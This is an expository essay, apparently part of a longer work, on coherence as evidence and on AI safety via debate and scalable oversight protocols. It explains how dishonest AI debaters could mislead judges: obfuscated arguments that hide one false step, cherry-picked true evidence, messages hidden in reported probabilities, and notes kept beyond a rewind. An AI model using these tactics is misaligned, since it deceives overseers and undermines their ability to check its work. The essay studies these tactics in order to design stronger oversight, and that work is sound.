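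Huemer rejects conditional independence, as he did in his defence of BonJour. He also denies that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. Two people who independently report A give better evidence than one person who reports it twice, although the content is the same. This seems right, but it means that an overseer can't judge coherence without knowing where the statements in a transcript came from.

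Huemer's third reply is that the theorems hold too few other things equal when comparing sets of statements. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* argues that each statement should have the same prior probability as its counterpart in the other set. This requirement excludes Bovens and Hartmann's example, because the prior probabilities of the three statements add up to 0.85 in the first set and 1.25 in the second. But if we hold too much equal, the sets can't differ in coherence. With only two statements, fixing the probability of each and the probability that both are true also fixes every probabilistic measure of coherence.

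According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ted Poston argued in 2021 that Huemer's original result comes from using probability theory at all, and that Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence avoids it. Even if Poston is right about probability theory, Thagard's theory doesn't show that coherence can create credibility from nothing, because it gives observations some credibility from the start.

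### What coherence is still good for

People rely on coherence in courts and in science, and it would be strange if they were simply mistaken. Shogenji's *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?* describes a simple model that helps explain why coherence seems to make truth more probable. In that model, a hypothesis's final probability depends completely on its prior probability and the strength of each piece of evidence. For the five weak witnesses, we can calculate the 0.78 from the prior probability and the five doublings without measuring coherence.

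Staffan Angere used computer simulations to look for a looser connection between coherence and truth. For almost every established measure of coherence, the more coherent of two sets was usually also the more probable. This makes coherence a useful rule of thumb when nobody is choosing the cases. An overseer should be more careful with it, because a debater can look for a case where it fails.

Roche argues in *On the truth-conduciveness of coherence* that coherence always makes truth at least slightly more probable. The increase may be tiny, however, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doesn't think it should give coherentists much comfort.

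Agreement may also be better evidence about the witnesses than about what they say. Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, responded to the impossibility results by asking whether more coherence makes it more probable that the *sources* are reliable. On some measures it does, at least in a standard case, but Schubert later proved that no measure does so in general. The ten-answer example is similar, since agreement there makes the answer more likely to be correct by making it more likely that the witnesses are truthful.

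Lydia McGrew instead asks how well a body of evidence hangs together *for* a particular hypothesis, rather than how well the contents of the reports fit one another. A muddy boot, an open window and a missing necklace might have little to do with one another, but together they can point to a burglary. McGrew shows that if the evidence as a whole supports a hypothesis, and each part contributes to that support, then the evidence is truth-conducive for it. This is a sensible description of what detectives do, but coherence in this sense already includes raising the probability of the hypothesis, so it can't explain why evidence that fits together should make the hypothesis more probable.

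Hartmann and Trpin offer a new measure, which divides the overlap between statements by what it would be if they were unrelated. Adding Rick's statement about the penguin raises this measure from 0.04 to 3.7, as one would hope. They tested it and three other overlap measures on random sets of two to seven statements. For each set, they generated possible worlds, gave them random probabilities and chose one as the real world. They scored each measure on how well it distinguished entirely true sets from sets that contained a falsehood, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than chance. Every measure beat chance, but even the best averaged less than 0.75. The new measure did about as well as a rival that takes far more computation.

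Hartmann and Trpin, though, required a piece of true evidence to raise the probability of each statement in those sets. The evidence could still favour a false statement. For example, the fact that Mary lives on a farm makes it more likely that she has a lamb, even if she has none. But the evidence linked each statement to the world, much as Lewis required each report to have some credibility. The simulations therefore support using coherence as a guide when such links exist, but they don't show whether it works for statements that somebody has made up.

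Incoherence is often easier to use than agreement. If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, and an overseer can know this without trusting either source. As with Neurath's bell, she can't tell from the contradiction alone which statement to reject, but she knows where to look. Small contradictions between witnesses can even strengthen the evidence where they agree. Two people who disagree about the colour of a robber's coat probably didn't rehearse their stories, so it means more if they pick out the same man. A dishonest debater that keeps its story consistent gives the overseer no such clues.

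## How can facts reach the judge of an AI debate?

A judge who reads only one side's story may never notice that it is false, but in a debate, an opponent has a reason to show her that it is. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using such opponents to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, each system states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

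The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues did not think this was true everywhere and said people would have to test it in each setting.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, discuss where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, made up of what each debater considers their strongest replies, and leaves out other relevant facts, such as the beaches or the weather. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would have given up on Alaska.

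The same approach can shorten a long technical dispute. Suppose Alice presents a 1,000-step calculation of the load that a bridge can carry. Bob says the result is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step. Alice states her result after step 500. If Bob accepts it, they disagree only about the last 500 steps. If he rejects it, they disagree about the first 500. Alice then states her result at the middle of the disputed half, and so on. Each round halves the number of disputed steps, so after about ten rounds they agree on the result before a single step and disagree on the result after it. The judge checks that step, and Alice wins if it is correct.

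The judge accepts the other 999 steps without looking at them, because Bob had every reason to dispute a bad one and didn't. This assumes Bob can tell which half contains the mistake, but an opponent who knows an argument is wrong can't always find the flaw.

### What a weak judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to work out how far this could go. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can solve problems in the class called P alone. If one AI system supplies a solution for it to check, it can also settle problems in the class called NP, as someone who couldn't solve a sudoku can still check a completed one.

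An opponent extends the judge's reach further. Alice has a winning strategy if there is a statement she can make such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement she can make, and so on, until the judge decides for her. If x₁, x₂ and so on are Alice's statements and y₁, y₂ and so on are Bob's, this condition is

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … the judge decides for Alice,

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Every problem in the class PSPACE can take this form. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So if both debaters play perfectly and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE.

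Counting primes is one example. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice says there are 170. Bob asks how many are above 500, and she says 75, when there are really 73. He asks for her count in each half of that range, picks a half where she is wrong, and continues until she has to say that a particular number is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and test that last number. If it is 527, the judge can see that it equals 17 × 31, so it isn't prime and Alice loses.

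Irving and colleagues offered these results as analogies. Real AI systems don't have unlimited computing power or play perfectly, and people are not algorithms.

### Primes and left-handed people

Now suppose the debaters disagree about how many of a town's 1,000 residents are left-handed. They can narrow the dispute in the same way, and after about ten rounds they will disagree about one resident. Somebody then has to watch that person write, because the judge can't work out by reasoning whether she is left-handed.

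Whether 527 is prime depends only on what the words mean and the rules of arithmetic, so a judge with enough time and skill can settle it without outside input. The number of left-handed residents could have been different, so finding it takes observation. Narrowing the dispute reduces the observations needed from 1,000 to one, but the judge still needs that one.

The judge must also be able to observe any of the residents, even though she will observe only one. If the debaters knew that nobody could reach the people on one street, a dishonest debater could put the whole error there. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind about how many bits, or yes/no facts, a judge must read from the debate and the input together. If a circuit of a million logic gates could compute the answer, 23 bits are enough. But if the answer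 depends on every one of *n* input bits, the judge's decision rule must be able to respond to each of them, which takes at least log₂ *n* bits. For a question that depends on all 1,000 residents, the minimum is ten.

Mathematical debates can include empirical claims too. If Alice cites a published theorem, the judge has to take her word that someone proved it. Under the instructions to judges in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on training language models on feedback from other models, nobody may use a calculator, run code or search the web. Alice may rely on facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree, but if she cites an advanced result without proving it in full, the judge must mark her solution as incorrect. The instructions include a warning that she might cite results that don't exist. A judge of empirical questions can't protect herself by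 requiring a proof, because a proof can't establish what result a clinical trial had.

Much of the theory of debate assumes that AI systems surpass people mainly in computing power. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think the advantage is more likely to come from facts about the world that AI systems have learned and people haven't. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general, but they think it succeeds because it has learned what natural proteins are like. If they are right, many of the questions people most want to settle by debate will resemble the one about left-handed residents.

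### Pixels

Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single nonzero pixels, up to a total of four or six. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could choose pixels that would mislead the judge.

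| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy with debate, liar not committed to one digit | Accuracy with debate, liar committed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment made a large difference because a liar that had not committed to a digit could adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed, and it won if the judge settled on any wrong digit. The figures in the last column are not directly comparable with the others because the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, but the honest debater got credit for an image only if it could beat all nine possible lies.

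The lies that worked were mostly about 8s and 9s. For instance, the dishonest debater could fairly easily pass off a 5 as an 8. The honest debater could have refuted this by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allowed it to reveal only nonzero pixels. So a judge can receive only facts and still be wrong, because the rules leave out the facts that would correct her.

### Quotations and human judgement

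In experiments on reading, such as the story experiment by Khan and colleagues, facts reach the judge through verified quotations instead of pixels. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), when debate beats consultancy in such experiments, it does so by giving the judge evidence from the hidden passage. A quotation check shows that the words are in the story, but not that the debater has interpreted them fairly.

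Other designs rely on human judgement. In the 2018 theory, the honest debater might need an astronomical amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, devised rules under which the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take. They also allowed the problem to include queries to an "oracle", a black box that returns answers without showing how it reached them. The oracle mainly represents human judgement, but it can also represent search results or readings from a camera or sensor. In the simplest version, Alice writes out all her work, Bob points to one supposed mistake, and the judge consults the oracle only about that, so the number of queries stays the same however long the work is.

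One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice has to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. She leaves one out and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%. Otherwise, Bob wins.

Alice doesn't control what the raters decide, but she supplies the text that explains her decision. The raters can tell whether a study describes a sensible method, but perhaps not whether its researchers made up their data. Their judgement is outside input about how the study looks to people, and only indirectly about caffeine.

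The human checks also happen only during training. When someone later asks the trained system a question, the debate runs without human feedback, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. Facts that people supplied during training can affect the new answer only through what the debaters learned from them.

### Checks that nobody has to make

Being able to check a claim can keep debaters honest even if nobody checks it. In a game built by Irving and colleagues, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which it is. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per game but can say anything about the others. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he has in effect admitted that she is right. In informal games, the researchers found it extremely difficult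 to lie.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a mathematical model of debate in which debaters describe individual features of the world and the judge can verify only one feature per debate. This single check makes lying about a feature a bad strategy, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test it.

Truthful statements can still leave the judge without an answer. Suppose the question is whether an even number of six switches are on, each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each debater can reveal five switches. One debater reveals five of the six, and the other reveals only irrelevant switches. The last of the six could still make the total odd or even, so the judge has learned nothing about the answer. If each debater could reveal six, either could settle the question alone. Kovařík and Carey proved that debate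 works in their model when each debater can reveal as many features as the answer depends on, but that allowing one fewer can lead to the largest possible error.

### An upper limit on accuracy

We can calculate the best accuracy that any judge could achieve from a given kind of debate. Suppose a drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the judge learns about it only from a transcript. Let P(S) be the probability that the transcript belongs to some set S if the drug is safe, and Q(S) the probability if it is unsafe. The total variation distance between the two cases, *d*, is the largest difference between P(S) and Q(S) over all sets of transcripts. It is 0 if every transcript is equally likely in both cases, and 1 if no transcript could occur in both.

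1. Let S be the set of transcripts after which the judge answers "safe". If the drug is safe, she is right with probability P(S). If it is unsafe, she is right with probability 1 − Q(S).
2. The two worlds are equally likely, so her accuracy is ½P(S) + ½[1 − Q(S)] = ½ + ½[P(S) − Q(S)].
3. P(S) − Q(S) can't be larger than *d*, so her accuracy can't be higher than (1 + *d*)/2.

If *d* is 0.2, no judge can be right more than 60% of the time, no matter how intelligent they are or how long they study the transcript. A judge reaches this limit by choosing the world in which the transcript was more likely, but that requires knowing how debaters behave in each world. A judge who misunderstands the debaters could do much worse.

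An ideal judge could work out the answer to a mathematical question without a transcript, so the debate doesn't have to supply any missing facts. Debate can help a real judge by reducing how much reasoning she has to do.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) shows that an AI judge can miss an error when it lacks the relevant facts. In one example, someone asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to say. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a range of prices.

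Kumar and colleagues at the AI company Hosho compared three judges on a larger collection of claims, using a measure on which guessing scores 50%. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. The best score without the sources was 58.7%, and the worst score with them was 77.5%. The judges without sources did slightly better than chance, perhaps because they already had some information about the topics.

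On another collection, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of a source found nearly all the errors it found with the whole source. This result is encouraging for debates that rely on short quotations. But Kumar and colleagues selected the passages closest to the claims under review, and a debater would select the ones that help it win.

### When lying is harder than telling the truth

The judge can sometimes learn about the facts without checking any of them. Suppose she can only listen while two debaters question each other about the drug. The honest debater can describe the evidence as it is, but the dishonest one has to invent details and may contradict itself. Say the honest debater gets through the questioning without contradicting itself 70% of the time and the dishonest one 50% of the time, independently of each other.

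| Who avoids contradiction | Probability if the drug is safe | Probability if it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both debaters | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Only the one arguing "safe" | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Only the one arguing "unsafe" | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If this is all the judge can go by, *d* is the difference between the two success rates, 0.2. She can reach the limit of 60% by believing the debater who avoids contradiction when only one does, and guessing otherwise. If the rates were 95% and 15%, she could be right 90% of the time.

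If neither debater had a reason to ask difficult questions, both might avoid contradiction every time, and *d* would be 0. Rewarding each debater for exposing the other can therefore raise *d*, even though the judge's only evidence about the drug is what the debaters tell her. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also let participants separately question copies of the same debater. Like the lying witnesses who chose their answers separately, a liar's copies would probably reveal the lie by disagreeing, unless the model always invents the same lie.

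All of this depends on lying being harder in some way than telling the truth. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. "I saw heads" is as easy to say after tails as after heads, so the judge's decision, and therefore the debaters' rewards, can't depend on how the coin landed. The same is true if the debaters don't know the answer, for example because nobody has tested the drug.

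If *d* is 0 for everything the judge will see, she can't improve on what she knew beforehand by extending the debate, repeating it or thinking harder. If *d* is small but above 0, repetition might help. A majority vote over 25 debates, each 60% accurate, would be right about 85% of the time if their errors were independent. But repeated debates between the same models about the same drug are likely to share errors.

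### The judge in the theory of 2026

Debate theory usually assumes that at least one debater will argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this unrealistic, since an overseer may not know whether she can trust any AI system. Older methods let a single untrusted system convince a weak judge, but they require a precise mathematical definition of the task and fail when the task includes a black box such as human judgement. Chen and colleagues found methods that work with one system and a black box if the result is robust, meaning it wouldn't change if a small share of the black box's answers were wrong.

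The judge then spot-checks the answers. Suppose a result would be the same even if 1% of the answers behind it were wrong. To defend a false result, the system must have misreported more than 1% of them, so 300 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. This holds whether there are 10,000 answers or ten million. But if a result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all, as in an election that one vote could decide.

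Spot checks are less useful if the system can adjust its later answers to fit the judge's earlier questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by saving the system's state and restoring it before each question, so that the system doesn't remember the earlier ones. This fails if the system can keep notes somewhere the restoration doesn't reach. In a small test, the judge needed a median of about 76 queries to verify computations that made as many as 67 million queries.

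*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds robustness into the rules of debate. Suppose the debaters agree to accept a claim if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says there are 66 such papers. If the claim fails this test, there are at most 49, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of these at random. If Alice says there are exactly 50, she might be wrong about only one, and Bob might have to check them all. The new rules let him win by showing that her case is this fragile. Otherwise, he can choose a paper for them to debate, and they continue until a human judges one small claim.

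This is a sensible rule when each paper involves an uncertain human judgement, but it means that Alice can't establish a claim that 50 papers support and 49 don't. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules for this kind of problem could do substantially better without using information about how people reach their judgements.

All these theories treat the human's answer as correct by definition. Zhang and colleagues instead allow for human mistakes in checking, and they count only the checks that a claim passes as evidence for it. The person can use the AI system's explanation to decide what to check next, but the explanation itself isn't evidence. Each check must also have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the system says. For example, someone reviewing a conference schedule can compare randomly chosen entries with fixed records of when speakers and rooms are available.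 If the schedule breaks just one of 200 requirements, she would have to check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the error.

Lechner and colleagues studied how a judge's mistakes affect debaters in training. The debaters have to learn from her verdicts what will convince her. In some cases the researchers constructed, each wrong verdict could lead the debaters to give several wrong answers, with no fixed limit on how many. A judge who is rarely wrong could therefore train debaters who are wrong much more often.

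## Can a false case be made as coherent as a true one?

The alternative-systems objection requires only that a coherent false account exists. A dishonest debater also has to find one and defend it against an opponent who is trying to refute it. Russell could imagine Bishop Stubbs hanged for murder without giving a date for the trial, but a debater who told that story would have to give one that fit the other dates in the bishop's life.

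### Why lying might be harder

Each answer a liar invents has to fit everything the liar has already said and everything the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game about a photograph that the judge can't see. Alice says that a certain spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who is pretending the picture shows a dog, says the spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green just above or below that spot, so Bob has to lie about those pixels too.

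If each new answer has a 5% chance of clashing with something the judge can check, independently of the others, a liar gets through 20 questions only 36% of the time. An opponent who knows where the story is weak can lower that chance. Irving and colleagues proposed that exposing one flaw should be enough to win, even if the other side made several arguments, so a liar would have to protect every part of its case.

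A debater that defends a false answer isn't lying if it believes the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to separate lying from being wrong. They asked four language models 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model kept its view when the question was reworded. The models then debated these questions with a weaker model as the judge, and were more persuasive when they defended their own views.

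This gives some support to the idea that lying is harder, but another result is evidence against it. A separate model compared the arguments that each debater had written for both sides, and it rated the ones against the debater's own view more highly. When the debaters could choose a side, they tended to choose the one they expected the judge to like. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether true answers are easier to defend than false ones that a model believes.

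### Flaws that nobody can find

We can rely on an opponent to expose a lie only if the opponent can find it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates in which people argued about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problem.

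At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to prevent this. For example, they made debaters state their claims separately, so that an opponent could pick one to dispute. They also had a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate explain what a debater's earlier statement meant, which made it harder for the debater to change the meaning later.

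Dishonest debaters then found a tactic that the new rules didn't stop. They built long arguments, called obfuscated arguments, in which nearly every step was true and neither side knew which step was false. The honest debater could be sure that the conclusion was wrong, perhaps because they had solved the problem another way, and still be unable to say where the argument failed.

Building one is surprisingly easy. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that seems about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

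1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater can defend each claim in the same way, using another uncertain statement, which gives four claims, only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

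Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it isn't clear how well the tactic works against a determined opponent. But people have believed flawed mathematical proofs for years, even when experts were looking for mistakes.

### Twenty checks in a thousand

An obfuscated argument defeats the method of halving a dispute. Suppose Bob knows that Alice's 1,000-step calculation for the bridge is wrong, because a similar bridge collapsed under a smaller load. She states her result after step 500, and he can't tell whether it is correct. If he guesses which half contains the mistake, and guesses again each time the remaining steps are halved, he has about one chance in 1,000 of reaching it.

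The judge could check steps at random instead. If one step is false, 20 checks find it only 2% of the time. The checks are much more likely to find a false step if the conclusion can be wrong only when many steps are false. The last column of the table assumes that the judge initially thought the calculation equally likely to be sound or to contain the stated number of false steps.

| False steps in a flawed calculation | Chance that 20 checks find one | Probability that the calculation is sound after 20 clean checks |
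|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 51% |
| 10 | 18% | 55% |
| 50 | 65% | 74% |
| 100 | 88% | 89% |

A dishonest opponent can exploit the same weakness. If Alice's calculation is correct, Bob can still say that it contains a mistake he can't locate, which is what an honest Bob would say about an obfuscated argument. The judge will find no error in any step of Alice's calculation, but 999 out of 1,000 steps in an obfuscated argument are also correct.

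Barnes and Christiano looked for features that distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any one of many steps fails, but honest arguments can be like this too. In two honest physics arguments they mapped, less than half of the argument took about 30 statements. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims. An obfuscated argument also isn't the debater's real reason for its answer, but the same can be true of an honest one. An honest expert may rely on intuition from years of practice, and then has to construct a different argument that a layperson can check.

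### Letting the opponent be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the opponent's task. Alice, the prover, still argues for an answer, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each part of her argument is.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward, which on average is larger the more probable Bob thinks her answer is.
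2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. These new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from the one Bob gave before, Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she predicted its direction, and loses in proportion if she predicted the wrong one.
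5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher stakes.
6. When the claim is small enough, a human judges it. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the human's verdict and whether she had predicted the direction.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. Suppose she splits the flawed bridge calculation into ten parts, then splits one of those into ten smaller parts, and then splits one of those into ten single steps. Bob says that the result is wrong and that exactly one of the first ten parts contains the mistake, but that he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each of those parts a 90% chance of being sound. By the same reasoning, he gives each smaller part 99% and each single step 99.9%. These numbers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from any of the splits.

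At the end, Alice can say that 99.9% is too low. If she does, she gains 0.001 the 999 times in 1,000 that the step she has reached is correct, and loses 0.999 the one time it is the false step. Her average gain is zero, even though Bob never had to find the mistake.

### Arguments that survive small errors

A dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities when the calculation is correct. Alice would then gain 0.001 every time, but that might not make up for the opening reward she lost when Bob called her answer wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable.

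An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being answered wrongly, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong. This must hold even if the errors tend to occur together. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each could make the conclusion wrong every time. For the claim supported by 66 of 99 papers, ρ is about 4, because Alice must be wrong about roughly a quarter of the 66 before the majority changes.

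The rewards are set for a particular ρ. With three rounds of splitting and ρ = 4, Alice earns 1/4⁴, or about 0.004, for a correct answer that Bob accepts. Bob can deny her this reward by insisting that her correct bridge calculation contains a hidden mistake, and he loses only 0.001 at the end for doing so. So Alice can know that her answer and every step are right and still earn too little. If the argument were stable, Bob would have to give at least one subclaim a badly wrong probability to do this, and Alice could pick that subclaim.

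The main theorem gives two guarantees, where *d* is the number of rounds of splitting:

- If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable throughout, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by telling the truth, however powerful Bob is.
- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to roughly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

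The theorem has two conditions. Nearly all questions must have stable arguments that Alice knows, and training must reach a point where Bob responds almost as well as he can and Alice chooses her strategy with this in mind. If both hold, Alice will answer nearly every question correctly. The 2025 preprint defined stability in a way that made the theorem false, and three researchers who joined the project corrected this in the July 2026 version.

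The guarantees apply to averages over many questions, so a judge can't use them to tell who is right in a particular debate. Bob may also be hard to find. He needs only moderately more computation than Alice if each claim has few subclaims, but the bound on his computation grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim per claim. The proof that he exists uses a procedure that nobody could run in practice because it needs the correct answers, so training would have to find him some other way.

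Lechner and colleagues show that this is a concern for debate in general. They constructed problems that two debaters could learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperated, but can't learn to solve when each is trying to win.

### Making the argument show its weak points

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for sensitive debate that handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. As in the example of the 99 papers, Bob either wins by showing that Alice's case is too fragile or picks a subclaim to debate further. He picks the subclaim at random, with probabilities that give him a fair chance of hitting any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion.

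If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round. After d rounds, he has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false claim that a human can judge. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this chance is at least 1 in 64, so repeating the debate 191 times would catch Alice at least 95% of the time. If each claim rested on 99 others, a human would have to judge about 970,000 small claims to check everything.

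This improves on prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, the guarantee applies to each question separately instead of to an average over many questions. Second, each debater does best by following the rules honestly whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't need a strategy tailored to a particular Alice. He has to understand how her argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which parts are false.

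Neither protocol makes the bridge calculation easier to defend. If the result depends on all 1,000 steps being right, Alice loses even when they are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and keep debate for evidence that depends on human judgement. This would suit the bridge calculation well, because a computer can reliably check all 1,000 steps. But the proof wouldn't show that the calculation used the right figure for the strength of the steel.

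### True statements that mislead

A debater can also build a false case entirely from true statements. Imagine 40 trials of a drug. Each has a 50% chance of a positive result if the drug works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A debater quotes two positive trials, and the judge confirms that both are genuine. If she treats them as a random sample, she will multiply the odds that the drug works by 100, raising her probability from 50% to 99%.

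But the debater would have chosen positive trials whenever it could. Even if the drug doesn't work, there is a 60% chance that at least two of the 40 trials are positive. The judge has learned only that two positive trials exist, which should raise her confidence that the drug works from 50% to 62%. An opponent can correct her by quoting the negative trials, if it knows about them and has room to mention them.

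Barnes and Christiano met a version of this problem in their experiments. A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but together suggested something false, and the honest debater had to choose a single claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano then let either side also dispute which answer the claims supported when taken together.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes how a debater can select true evidence in a way that its opponent may have no reason to correct. Two debaters argue about whether a bridge is unsafe, and the one who correctly says it is wins. But that debater chooses true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict is correct, but the judge may also form a view about maintenance, which nobody debated.

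The paper analyzes this in a debate where one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any that are too far off. The first debater hides a message in the reports by moving each one slightly up or down. Small enough changes barely affect its chance of winning, but over many rounds they can reveal the message. If the opponent can also challenge the average error over the last 100 reports, it can detect a steady bias about ten times smaller than it could in a single report, but the judge has to do more checking.

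These results measure how much the transcript reveals about the hidden message, which could be true, so they don't show that a judge would come to believe something false. But a debater could presumably use the same freedom to favour a false explanation, and rewards based only on the verdict about safety wouldn't discourage it.

### Catching a lie that nobody expected

If debate training works, the debaters stop lying and the judge comes to expect the truth. If she then catches a lie, it is hard to say what she should conclude. If she was certain that neither debater would ever say anything false, the lie had zero probability whether the answer was right or wrong, so Bayes' theorem requires her to divide zero by zero.

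The overseer needs some idea of how often defenders of right and wrong answers make false statements. Say she is 95% confident in an answer, and then catches its defender in a false statement. If defenders of right answers make false statements in 1% of debates and defenders of wrong answers in 3%, her confidence should fall to 86%. If the second figure is 30%, it should fall to 39%. The better the training has worked, the fewer cases she has for estimating these rates.

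The effect of a false statement also depends on how much the conclusion relies on it. A single false step invalidates the bridge calculation, though the bridge might still be strong enough, but one unsound study out of 66 hardly affects a majority.

In training, the judge can avoid some of this difficulty by separating the reward from her own belief about the answer. Irving and colleagues suggested telling judges to punish misleading statements even if the debate then fails to settle the original question. A debater caught lying could then lose even if the judge still thought its answer was probably right. They also worried that debaters that had become honest might lose the ability to expose lies, so one could go back to lying and win for a while.

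Under the rules for sensitive debate, an honest Alice who knows a stable argument never loses, provided the human at the end is never mistaken. A single loss would then prove that something was wrong with her case. But if the human misjudges 1% of small claims at random, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates, while a dishonest one who is caught one time in 64 loses about 2.5%. Over 191 debates, the judge should expect about two losses from the honest Alice and five from the dishonest one. The judge would have to count losses instead of treating the first as proof, and counting wouldn't help if the human misjudged the same claims every time.

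### What the judge can find out

The judge can observe some of the conditions that favour the true case in the debate itself. She can see whether each side gains by exposing the other. If the debaters have agreed on how the subclaims support the conclusion, she or Bob can calculate how many subclaims would have to be false to overturn the conclusion.

It is much harder to tell whether Bob would find a flaw if there were one. Suppose the judge starts with 50% confidence in Alice's argument. If Bob finds 90% of flaws, his failure to find any should raise her confidence to 91%. If he finds only 2%, it should raise it to 51%. Barnes and Christiano point out that an honest debater may know from long experience that a flaw would have been found, and still be unable to prove this to the judge.

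Prover-estimator debate offers a possible test of whether training has succeeded. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an overseer can tell from the average payoff of Alice, the prover, because a prover who is often wrong will earn less than a threshold. But this is true only if Bob, the estimator, is playing well, because Alice could also earn a high payoff with wrong answers if Bob is bad at estimating probabilities.

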